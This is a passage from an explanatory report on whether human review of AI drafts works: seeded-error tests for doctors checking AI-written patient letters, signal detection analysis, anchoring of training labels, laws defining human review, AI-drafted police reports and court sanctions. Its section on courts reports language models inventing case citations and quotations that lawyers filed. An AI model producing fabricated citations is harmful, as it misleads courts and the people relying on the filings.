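4. Mix the drafts into the reviewers' usual software and workload. Tell reviewers that the test exists, but not which drafts belong to it.
5. Record whether each reviewer corrected the error before release, and whether she changed the substance of any sound draft.
6. Ask other doctors to answer the same messages without a draft, to see which mistakes people make anyway.
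7. Repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

The list in step 1 should reflect how severe an error is and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm, as well as how often it occurs. Williams (2026) separates these three factors in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of court rules on AI in New York. A list based on frequency alone would put awkward phrasing first. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) altered research papers in ways that would also suit letters, such as changing a number, strengthening a claim beyond the evidence and reversing a conclusion.

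The list of planted errors should also include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. People may differ from AI reviewers, but a test with only visible mistakes would probably overstate their ability too. An omission is easy to plant, for example by deleting the question about swollen lips from a sound draft for the man with the cough.

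Errors planted to test a reviewer can be too easy to spot. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people judged 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers and found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. A reviewer could catch such an error without knowing the subject. Mistakes that the drafting software actually made are safer to use, because they come with the fluent text that normally surrounds them.

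*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a similar procedure for testing AI judgement and adds a comparison between neutral instructions and an explicit request to look for errors. Suppose doctors catch 80% of seeded errors when asked to look for them but only 30% in ordinary work. They have the knowledge but aren't using it, so the hospital should look at their workload and screens. If they catch 30% either way, reminding them to be careful is unlikely to help.

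### Keeping seeded errors away from patients

The simplest safeguard is to run the whole test as a simulation, as Biro and colleagues did. A hospital may also want to test doctors in their ordinary work by placing drafts with planted errors in the live inbox.

Airports already do something like this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. The system adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray of a traveller's bag and notifies the screener that it was a test as soon as she spots it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

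When an airport screener misses a gun in a test image, nobody is harmed, because the gun doesn't exist. But approving a letter normally sends it, so a hospital should never put a seeded error into a reply to a real patient. It can instead invent the patient and the message, with a full chart but no working address or pharmacy. The software should send a reply only if it can confirm that the recipient is real, so that a fault delays a genuine letter instead of sending a false one.

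Someone other than the reviewers should hold the list of seeded drafts and check every day that none has left the system. Nurses and pharmacists who might act on a seeded letter also need protection. A trial run with harmless seeds, such as a misspelled street name, would show whether the block works before anyone adds a dangerous dose. After each decision, the software can notify the doctor that the draft was a test and show her the error. The hospital should then remove the invented patient from its records.

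### Sensitivity and the leaning towards acceptance

The test includes sound drafts because a reviewer who objects to everything would score well on catch rate alone. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we can't tell whether the best system, which made 71 catches, also objected to hundreds of sound passages.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing such results with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well people can detect errors) from response bias (how readily they report an error given the evidence they perceive). Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, although someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

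The usual model assumes that every draft gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Bad drafts seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and she changes any draft that exceeds her personal threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, two formulas describe her:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(rate of needless changes)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(rate of needless changes)]

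Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, and is 0 for a reviewer who can't tell good drafts from bad. The bias c is 0 for a reviewer with no leaning and positive for one who leans towards acceptance.

Suppose a doctor corrects 30% of bad drafts and needlessly alters 10% of good ones. Since z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, her sensitivity (d′) is 0.76 and her bias (c) is 0.90. She has some ability to tell the drafts apart, but she leans strongly towards accepting them. With the same sensitivity and no bias, she would correct 65% of the bad drafts and alter 35% of the good ones. To correct 76% of the bad drafts while altering only 10% of the good ones, she would need a d′ of 2.0.

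Training should mainly raise sensitivity, if it teaches doctors what this software gets wrong and where in the chart to look. More time can also raise it, but only if doctors spend that time on the chart. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that poor interfaces, too little time and gaps in training can stop overseers from noticing the relevant cues.

Pressure to find more errors can lower a reviewer's threshold for reporting one without making the reviewer better at recognizing them. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, had 60 people without medical training look for cancers in mammograms. They falsely told one group that it was missing about 40% of the cancers and that most people missed 20%. That group missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but it raised more false alarms, and its sensitivity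 (d′) did not change. In a second experiment, where the false feedback covered both misses and false alarms, misses did not fall and false alarms rose. An incentive for doctors would probably raise d′ only if it made them consult the chart.

This model doesn't fit letters perfectly, because a doctor can change a bad draft and leave the error in, as several physicians did in Biro and colleagues' study. The hospital should count a change as a catch only if it corrects the error, and report other changes to bad drafts separately. It shouldn't count wording changes in sound drafts as false alarms.

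### What gets through

The table below is an illustration, not an estimate for any hospital. It assumes the same doctor and 1,000 drafts, 7% of them unsafe. The 7% is close to the share of ratings in which the Boston oncologists saw a risk of severe harm, and the 30% catch rate is close to the rate in Biro and colleagues' simulation.

| | Corrected or needlessly altered | Released unaltered | Total |
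|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drafts | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Sound drafts | 93 | 837 | 930 |
| All drafts | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

With her review, 49 unsafe letters go out instead of 70. She approves 886 drafts as they stand, and her approval reduces the chance that a draft is unsafe from 7% to 5.5%.

If she stopped leaning towards acceptance but got no better at telling unsafe drafts from sound ones, she would let only 25 unsafe letters go out and would alter 328 sound drafts. For each additional unsafe draft she corrected, she would needlessly alter about ten more sound ones. That may be justified when the error is a missed blood clot, but not when it is a wrong opening time.

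*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) weighs time saved against errors by dividing the minutes the software saves per document by the additional errors per document it lets through, compared with unaided work. If the software saves 18 minutes per document and lets through three more errors per 100 documents, the result is 18 / 0.03, or 600 minutes saved per additional error. The software is worth using only if such an error takes less than that to correct. The calculation needs a blind audit of the unaided work as well, and it is of little use for errors that can't be corrected.

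Small tests can't support strong claims. To claim with 95% confidence that a reviewer catches more than 90% of errors, the hospital needs her to catch at least 29 seeded errors without missing any. If her true rate were only 90%, she would have a 0.9^29, or 4.7%, chance of catching all 29. With 28 errors, the chance would be 5.2%, just above the 5% limit. If she misses one, she needs to catch 45 out of 46 to support the same claim. A doctor who catches 9 of 29 could have a true rate from about 15% to 51%.

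If one draft in 50 is a test, a doctor must handle 1,450 drafts to see 29 tests. A hospital can get an answer sooner by pooling its doctors' results, but the pooled figure describes the department and may hide a doctor who catches nothing. The hospital also needs enough tests of each kind of error, since catching 29 wrong doses is weak evidence that a doctor would notice missing questions.

### Why rare errors are harder to find

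Reviewers who see mostly good drafts may get worse at spotting the bad ones. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and they have studied it mainly in visual search. Kunar and colleagues cite an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to Becker and colleagues, trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

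*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to report nothing (g = 1.80), but their ability to tell whether a target was present (sensitivity) did not reliably change. The shift is probably smaller than this estimate, because smaller studies found larger effects, which may indicate publication bias. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the misses mainly to lapses of attention.

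None of these experiments involved reviewing letters, which takes more than looking for a shape. But their results are consistent with *For the record*, which found that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those reviewers had good reason to expect mistakes, although a misheard word is also easier to notice than bad advice.

Several remedies have worked poorly. Kunar and colleagues report that making people respond more slowly did little to reduce the effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of seven manipulations in an earlier study increased detection. That manipulation, short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, also increased false alarms. Rewards for finding rare targets have helped in some experiments, including work reported in *Graded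 prioritisation of targets in search*.

Seeded errors may also be a partial remedy. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Adding test displays, each with a target and feedback, raised detection on the ordinary displays from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, people improved only on the kinds of target that appeared in the tests. A hospital that seeds only wrong doses may therefore make its doctors better at catching wrong doses but no better at catching omissions. The tests also made up a quarter of all displays, a far higher share than would be practical in any clinic.

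Feedback needs care because Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards reporting no target in studies that gave feedback after every trial. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the tests. A hospital could likewise reveal each seeded error without confirming every ordinary approval. It could also pay for a second reader, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

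### What happens to review as drafts improve

Suppose a better model reduces the share of unsafe drafts from 7% to 1%, and the doctor's catch rate falls from 30% to 10% because she now rarely sees a problem. Of 1,000 drafts, 10 are now unsafe and 9 of those go out, compared with 49 before. Patients are much safer, but her review stops only one unsafe letter per 1,000 drafts, so last year's test result would greatly overstate what her approval adds.

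Review can shrink even when nobody's attention lapses. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute would cost more than it saves. At that point, the chance that the document still contains an error is:

κ / (c − R)

Here c is the number of minutes lost when an error gets out, and R is the number of minutes it takes to fix one during review. If κ is 5, c is 600 and R is 10, the result is 0.85%. The formula doesn't include the error rate of the drafts. If 10% of drafts are bad, the reviewer checks each for 12.3 minutes, and if 2% are bad, for 4.3 minutes, but errors remain in 0.85% of the documents either way. In this model, better drafts save time but don't make the finished work safer until fewer than 0.85% are bad, when checking takes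 more time than it saves.

A reviewer who trusts the drafts too much works faster but misses more errors. One who believes that 1% of drafts are bad when 10% are stops after less than a minute, and lets through ten times as many errors as one who knows the true rate. Lijo tested this by having an AI review briefs that contained nine figures each. With a tenfold underestimate of the error rate, the AI checked seven fewer figures than it did with the true rate, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. This is not evidence about people, but telling doctors how often the software is currently wrong takes little effort.

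A hospital may eventually want to stop reviewing some kinds of letter. In Lijo's example, auditors would have to check 352 drafts of that kind and find no bad ones to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% are bad.

### Approval rates, edit rates and review times

Figures on approvals, edits and time can't replace a test, even though hospitals already have them. In the illustration, a perfect reviewer would correct the 70 unsafe drafts and approve the other 93% unchanged. The doctor who catches 30% of the unsafe drafts approves 88.6% of all drafts. Anyone who compared only approval or edit rates would think she was stricter than the perfect reviewer, even though most of her changes were needless.

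*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI-built software, suggests comparing how often a reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. Someone who never overrides a machine that makes errors isn't reviewing it. Matching rates are much less informative. If 7% of an AI's drafts contain errors, a doctor who changes 7% of them may be changing the wrong ones.

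Lijo's thought experiment about two analysts shows why review times can mislead. Both receive an AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the original filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes than the first but leaves both errors for someone else to find.

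A very short review time suggests that the reviewer didn't check the work, since nobody can check a chart in five seconds. But reviewers can also be interrupted, so a long time doesn't necessarily mean they checked carefully.

Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't show whether their approval means anything. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw an AI that wrote code. They were confident but missed defects that had no visible signs, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

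### Edited drafts and corrected labels as training data

Developers can also use reviewed work to improve a model, by scoring the model against it, training the model to imitate it, or training the model to prefer the edited text to the original draft. These methods work well if reviewers correct what is wrong. If reviewers are anchored to the draft, they may leave the model's mistakes in, and developers will then treat those mistakes as correct answers.

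Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much this can inflate a model's score. They recruited 410 people online to assign themes to excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, the excerpts came from discussions of health and COVID-19 vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts without help, and other groups of five labelled them after seeing GPT-4's suggestions. The researchers then treated the majority's choice as the correct answer.

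When people could not see GPT-4's labels, 40% of those labels matched the majority's choice. When people saw them as suggestions, 81% to 87% did, depending on how the screen presented them. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them more confident. People who saw the suggestions did not fail more of the basic comprehension checks, so such checks would not have revealed the influence.

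The researchers scored GPT-4 with F1, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of correct labels that it found. A perfect match scores 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when the answer key was the majority's labels from people working unaided, and the same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.79 when the key came from people who had seen its suggestions. The score of Llama, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

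Some of the change may have been an improvement. The themes were open to interpretation, people working alone often disagreed, and a suggestion could draw attention to a theme they had overlooked. Experts might also resist suggestions better than these workers did. But the suggestions changed the findings as well as the score. The unaided majority found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 excerpts, while people who had seen GPT-4's labels found it in 19.

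The same thing could happen with letters. In the illustration, a developer who counted the doctor's corrections would find 21 unsafe drafts in 1,000 and put the model's error rate at 2.1% instead of 7%. The 49 unsafe letters she missed would join the training data as approved examples. Of the 114 drafts she altered, 93 were already sound, so the model would learn more from her needless changes than from her corrections.

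Another risk of training a model to need fewer edits is that it could learn to write more readable text without getting the medicine right. In Hazra and colleagues' experiment, people edited more readable text less.

Edits are still useful for learning style, because reviewers readily change wording they dislike. For medical content, a developer can learn from a correction that someone has checked against the chart, but shouldn't treat an unedited sentence as confirmed. The hospital can also set aside some messages for doctors to answer before they see any draft, and score the model only against those replies. Every stored label or letter should include a note of whether the person had seen the machine's version first.

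## What the law accepts as human review, and what records show it

A hospital can measure how often a doctor catches known errors, but none of the main laws on human review requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of them. Depending on the law, the person must have influenced the decision, been able to override the machine, examined the substance of a text, or written it. A doctor who approves a draft could therefore meet one law's requirement but not another's.

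### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars organisations from letting software alone make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee take the last step. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of that problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment.

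A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

The court disagreed, holding that the term "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated it automatically. The score also affected the woman significantly because, as the German court had found, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. A score is therefore an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant couldn't get an explanation from SCHUFA, because it wouldn't have made the decision, or from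 the bank, because it generally doesn't know how the score works.

The CJEU looked at how closely the banks' decisions followed the score, not at whether bank staff had the power to ignore it. A lender can't easily hide that pattern by having staff sign off on each decision. But the pattern is ambiguous, since loan officers who studied every file and agreed with an accurate score would produce it too. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the conclusion also depends on the German court's factual finding. A lender whose staff often depart from the score might therefore get a different result.

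By the same reasoning, a court might treat an AI-drafted refusal of a benefit as the decision if caseworkers send nearly every such draft unchanged. However, the judgment concerned only a score and did not settle the question for drafts.

### Meaningful human involvement

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), an amended part of the Data Protection Act 2018, applies the same test to law enforcement.

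A decision that fails the test is usually still lawful if the organisation tells people about it and lets them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The law firm Hogan Lovells stresses that this later intervention is different from involvement, which happens while the decision is being made, so an automated decision still counts as automated even if people can appeal to a person.

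The Act sets a much lower standard of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives a person no opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision that an officer could have influenced but never looked at would therefore not count as entirely automated.

For everyone else, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has drafted guidance on what "meaningful" requires. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

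- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should review every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed, and designing the system isn't enough either. The ICO also tells organisations to keep a record of how the person was involved.

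These criteria overlap with Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, especially causal power and knowledge of the situation. The criteria don't mention time, but the ICO's findings on recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement* show why it matters. Most of the employers it describes believed that their software only supported human decisions, but managers facing many applications often concentrated on those with the highest scores.

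In one case study, software marks candidates green, amber or red, and the hiring manager is trained to review them all. The manager studies the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The same manager can therefore meaningfully review some candidates but not others, and a department's policy or training records would not show this.

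The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A statutory code will follow, and courts will have to take it into account. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the draft also doesn't cover law enforcement, so police forces are subject to the same legal test without this guidance.

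### The power to override

The EU's AI Act instead regulates what the system and the employer must make possible. Under the main rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

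Most of this concerns what the overseer is able to do, so a system could comply even if its overseer approved every error. The awareness requirement looks especially weak, because warnings did not reduce the influence of biased writing assistants in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects two causes of automation bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it.

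Article 14 requires a specific act of review in one case. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

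### Review that removes a label

Article 50(4) of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, gives organisations a direct reason to claim that a person reviewed a text. Anyone who uses AI professionally to write or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it as AI-generated or manipulated. No label is required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

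The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) define human review as deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Checking the facts is the minimum. Editorial control means that an editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the substance, and uses it. Spell-checking, review by another AI, a written policy on its own, and quick approval without engaging with the content do not qualify.

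The exception also no longer applies if an AI makes a substantive change after an editor approves an article. A newsroom that runs its finished articles through an AI for final improvements could lose the exception without realising.

This is the strictest definition of review in these rules, but it covers only published text. The Commission excludes private professional correspondence, so the doctor's letter about the cough needs no label even if she didn't read it. An AI-generated storm warning on a weather institute's social media page needs one unless a suitable person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

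The record-keeping requirements are much less demanding. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, asks signatories to name the person or organisation responsible and describe the staff and procedures that ensure review. Media companies may rely on their existing procedures. The code explicitly says that signatories don't have to document individual reviews, so a publisher could have a good review policy but no evidence that anyone had checked a particular article.

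This leniency makes sense because documenting every check would burden small publishers and could expose confidential journalism. But an inspector who doubts that anyone reviewed an article will have little to examine. Breaking the labelling rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Who wrote it, and who checked it

Copyright law also considers the human contribution to AI-assisted work, but the test is who authored the expression rather than who checked it. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (January 2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't currently give people enough control over the output to make them its authors, however long they spend writing them.

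One of its examples is an AI image made from a detailed prompt for a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed or pose, or the human hand that appeared in the picture. The Office also rejected the argument that choosing to adopt an output makes a person its author.

People can own the copyright in what they contribute. This includes their own text or drawing if it remains perceptible in the output, a creative selection or arrangement of AI material, and sufficiently creative changes to that material. The Office decides case by case and sets no minimum percentage.

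Courts have confirmed that a machine can't be the author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in March 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture whose owner had named his AI system as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Because the owner hadn't claimed any human authorship in his application, the case doesn't show how much editing is enough to make a person an author.

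Authorship and review can come apart completely. Suppose one doctor compares every line of a draft with the patient's chart, finds it correct and sends it unchanged. Another rewrites the whole letter in her own style without opening the chart. The rules would treat them roughly as follows:

| Rule | Checks everything, changes nothing | Rewrites the style, checks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA judgment, for significant decisions | May not help if outcomes almost always follow the machine | Also no help, since the recommendation is the same |
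| UK test, for significant decisions | Counts as meaningful if she had real authority to change the outcome | Doesn't count |
| AI Act, Article 14, for high-risk systems | The system can comply | The system can comply |
| AI Act, Article 50(4), for published text | Counts as review | Doesn't count |
| US copyright | No authorship | May own the copyright in her new wording |

Software that certifies a text as "80% human" might help someone register a copyright, but the certification is poor evidence that anyone checked the facts.

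### Police reports

Police reports raise the same problem, with higher stakes. Prosecutors use them to decide on charges, and defence lawyers use them to question officers who may no longer remember the event. Axon, which makes body cameras, launched a tool called Draft One in 2024 that writes a first version. It works like this:

1. Software transcribes the audio from the officer's body camera.
2. A language model turns the transcript into a narrative. It works from the sound and doesn't analyse the video images.
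3. The draft contains bracketed gaps where the officer should add information, such as what she saw.
4. The officer fills in or removes the gaps, edits the text, confirms that she has reviewed it and that it is accurate, and copies it into the police records system.

Some errors are easy to catch. In Heber City, Utah, a test report stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Errors are much harder to catch when the sentence looks normal, for example if the camera records a bystander saying "he pushed her" and the draft attributes the words to the victim.

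An AI draft can also include details that an officer doesn't remember. An officer in Oklahoma City told the Associated Press in 2024 that his draft included the colour of a car, which another officer had mentioned but he didn't remember hearing. The detail made the report more complete, but he would be testifying partly about something he had learned from the draft, and nobody could tell from the final text which parts he remembered. The American Civil Liberties Union has raised this concern about memory and argued that police shouldn't use AI to draft their reports.

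In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI tools for the time being. It feared that officers would miss an error in a report and certify it as true.

### The deleted first drafts

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One did not save the original draft. An Axon product manager had said the company designed it that way to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Once the officer copied the text and closed the window, nobody could compare the AI's version with hers.

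There is a case for deleting drafts. Officers have never had to keep every unfinished version of a report they wrote themselves, the recording still exists, and the signed report is the official version. If drafts were kept, a defence lawyer could also make a harmless correction look suspicious.

But the recording can't show who wrote a sentence. Suppose a report states that a man "reached towards his waistband", and the officer testifies that she saw this. If the first draft has a bracketed gap at that point, she supplied the detail. If the sentence was already there, the software produced it from the audio, and the lawyer has good reason to ask whether she saw the movement or only approved the words. Of these documents, only the first draft could settle where the sentence came from. That strengthens the argument for keeping it, though it wouldn't show whether she watched the video before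 signing.

California and Utah both require police to disclose their use of AI, but only California requires them to keep the first draft:

| | California (SB 524, from January 2026) | Utah (SB 180, from May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report must state that AI wrote all or part of it and name the program | The report must state that it contains AI-generated content |
| Officer's confirmation | A signature verifying that the officer reviewed the report and that its facts are true | A certification that the author checked the report for accuracy |
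| First AI draft | The agency must keep it for as long as the report | No equivalent rule |
| Audit trail | The agency must record who used the AI and which footage it drew on | No equivalent rule |

California's law also provides that an AI draft is not the officer's statement, which partly addresses the worry about embarrassing drafts. The audit trail it requires identifies the footage the software used but doesn't show what the officer watched. An officer who signs after ten seconds could therefore leave the same required records as one who replays the whole incident.

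### Invented citations in court

More failures of human approval have been publicly documented in courts than in almost any other institution, mainly because anyone can look up a citation. Language models sometimes invent cases, and lawyers have cited them in filings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or suggested that someone had relied on invented material. It contained more than 700 decisions by the end of 2025 and grew further in 2026. Many involved people representing themselves.

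In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its contents, whether a person or an AI wrote them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited six invented cases and stood by them when questioned. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated.

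Some judges have concluded that fines aren't enough. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, although only one of them had used ChatGPT. The other two had let filings go out under their names without checking the citations.

Judges have made the same mistake. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce ruling that relied on two nonexistent cases. One side's lawyer had apparently drafted the ruling, and the trial judge had signed it. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the US Senate that their staff had used AI to help draft rulings that contained errors and went out before the usual checks. Wingate then required a second law clerk to review each draft, with printed copies of every cited case attached.

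That last measure is useful evidence as well as a safeguard. The printouts show that the cases exist, but they don't prove that the clerk read them. Someone still has to check that each case supports the argument, and a misdescribed real case is much harder to spot than an invented one.

These cases were discovered partly because lawyers have opponents who are paid to find their mistakes. A patient who receives a bad letter usually has nobody to check it, so the low number of known failures in medicine may be due more to a lack of checking than to careful review by doctors.

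### Who gets the blame

Courts have good reason to punish a lawyer who could have looked up a case in two minutes, but it is less clear that a doctor with 60 drafts in her inbox should carry the same blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

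In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it makes governments more comfortable with faulty tools, because a person is supposed to catch the errors. Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to democratic review.

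Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, also criticizes people who treat oversight as "a panacea". Other researchers think oversight can be repaired. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers should state the person's intended role and regulate the person and the machine as one system. Aviation regulators already do something like this when they set rules for cockpit design, training and rest. Sterz and colleagues' conditions and Langer and colleagues' proposed tests are also attempts to repair oversight.

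Green accepts oversight that works, and the reformers accept that much of today's does not, so they disagree mainly about what to do until there is evidence that a review works. The reformers might let a hospital start using a drafting tool and improve the review as it learns, while Green would have it test the reviewers first. Green's order is safer where an error could kill someone, because the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed most of the planted errors, and a hospital can run that kind of test before any patient receives a letter.

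Testing first would also make blame fairer. If a hospital knows that its doctors catch 30% of dangerous drafts under their normal workload, it can't convincingly blame the next missed error on one doctor's carelessness.

### Records that show who decided

When something goes wrong, an outsider needs more than the final document and a signature. Labels and watermarks don't help much. A watermark can show that an AI was involved but can't distinguish text the model wrote from text a person heavily edited, as Tamsin Mackay points out in *Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect* (2026). A transcript alone can't prove who had the ideas either.

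People can answer more of these questions with a provenance record, a log of who or what produced each part of a text and when. But the record may contain sensitive information, and staff may feel watched. The software should collect most of it automatically, so that overruling a draft doesn't create extra paperwork. The record should last as long as the document. Users of high-risk systems will have to keep logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, but a patient may not discover harm until later.

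The following records would let an outsider reconstruct most of what happened to the letter about the cough:

- The material the software received, its full instructions and the version of the model. These show what the hospital and the supplier decided before the doctor saw anything.
- The first draft, unaltered, and any later AI output. Without them, nobody can tell which recommendation came from the machine.
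- Any view the doctor recorded before she saw the draft, with the time. This is the best evidence in a single case of what the draft changed.
- Each later change, with the time and whether a person or an AI made it. This also reveals changes made after approval.
- The parts of the chart she opened while the draft was on her screen. They don't prove that she read the blood tests, but if she never opened them in that time, she probably didn't check the draft against them.
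- The name and role of the person who approved the letter, the exact version she approved, and whether she could have rejected it or asked a colleague.
- The number of drafts waiting for her and how long she had spent on the previous ones. These help to show whether the hospital gave her a realistic chance to check.
- The department's latest results on seeded errors of the same kind, with the date and the version of the model. These show what the hospital knew about its reviewers when it relied on them.
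- The letter as the patient received it, and any later correction or complaint.
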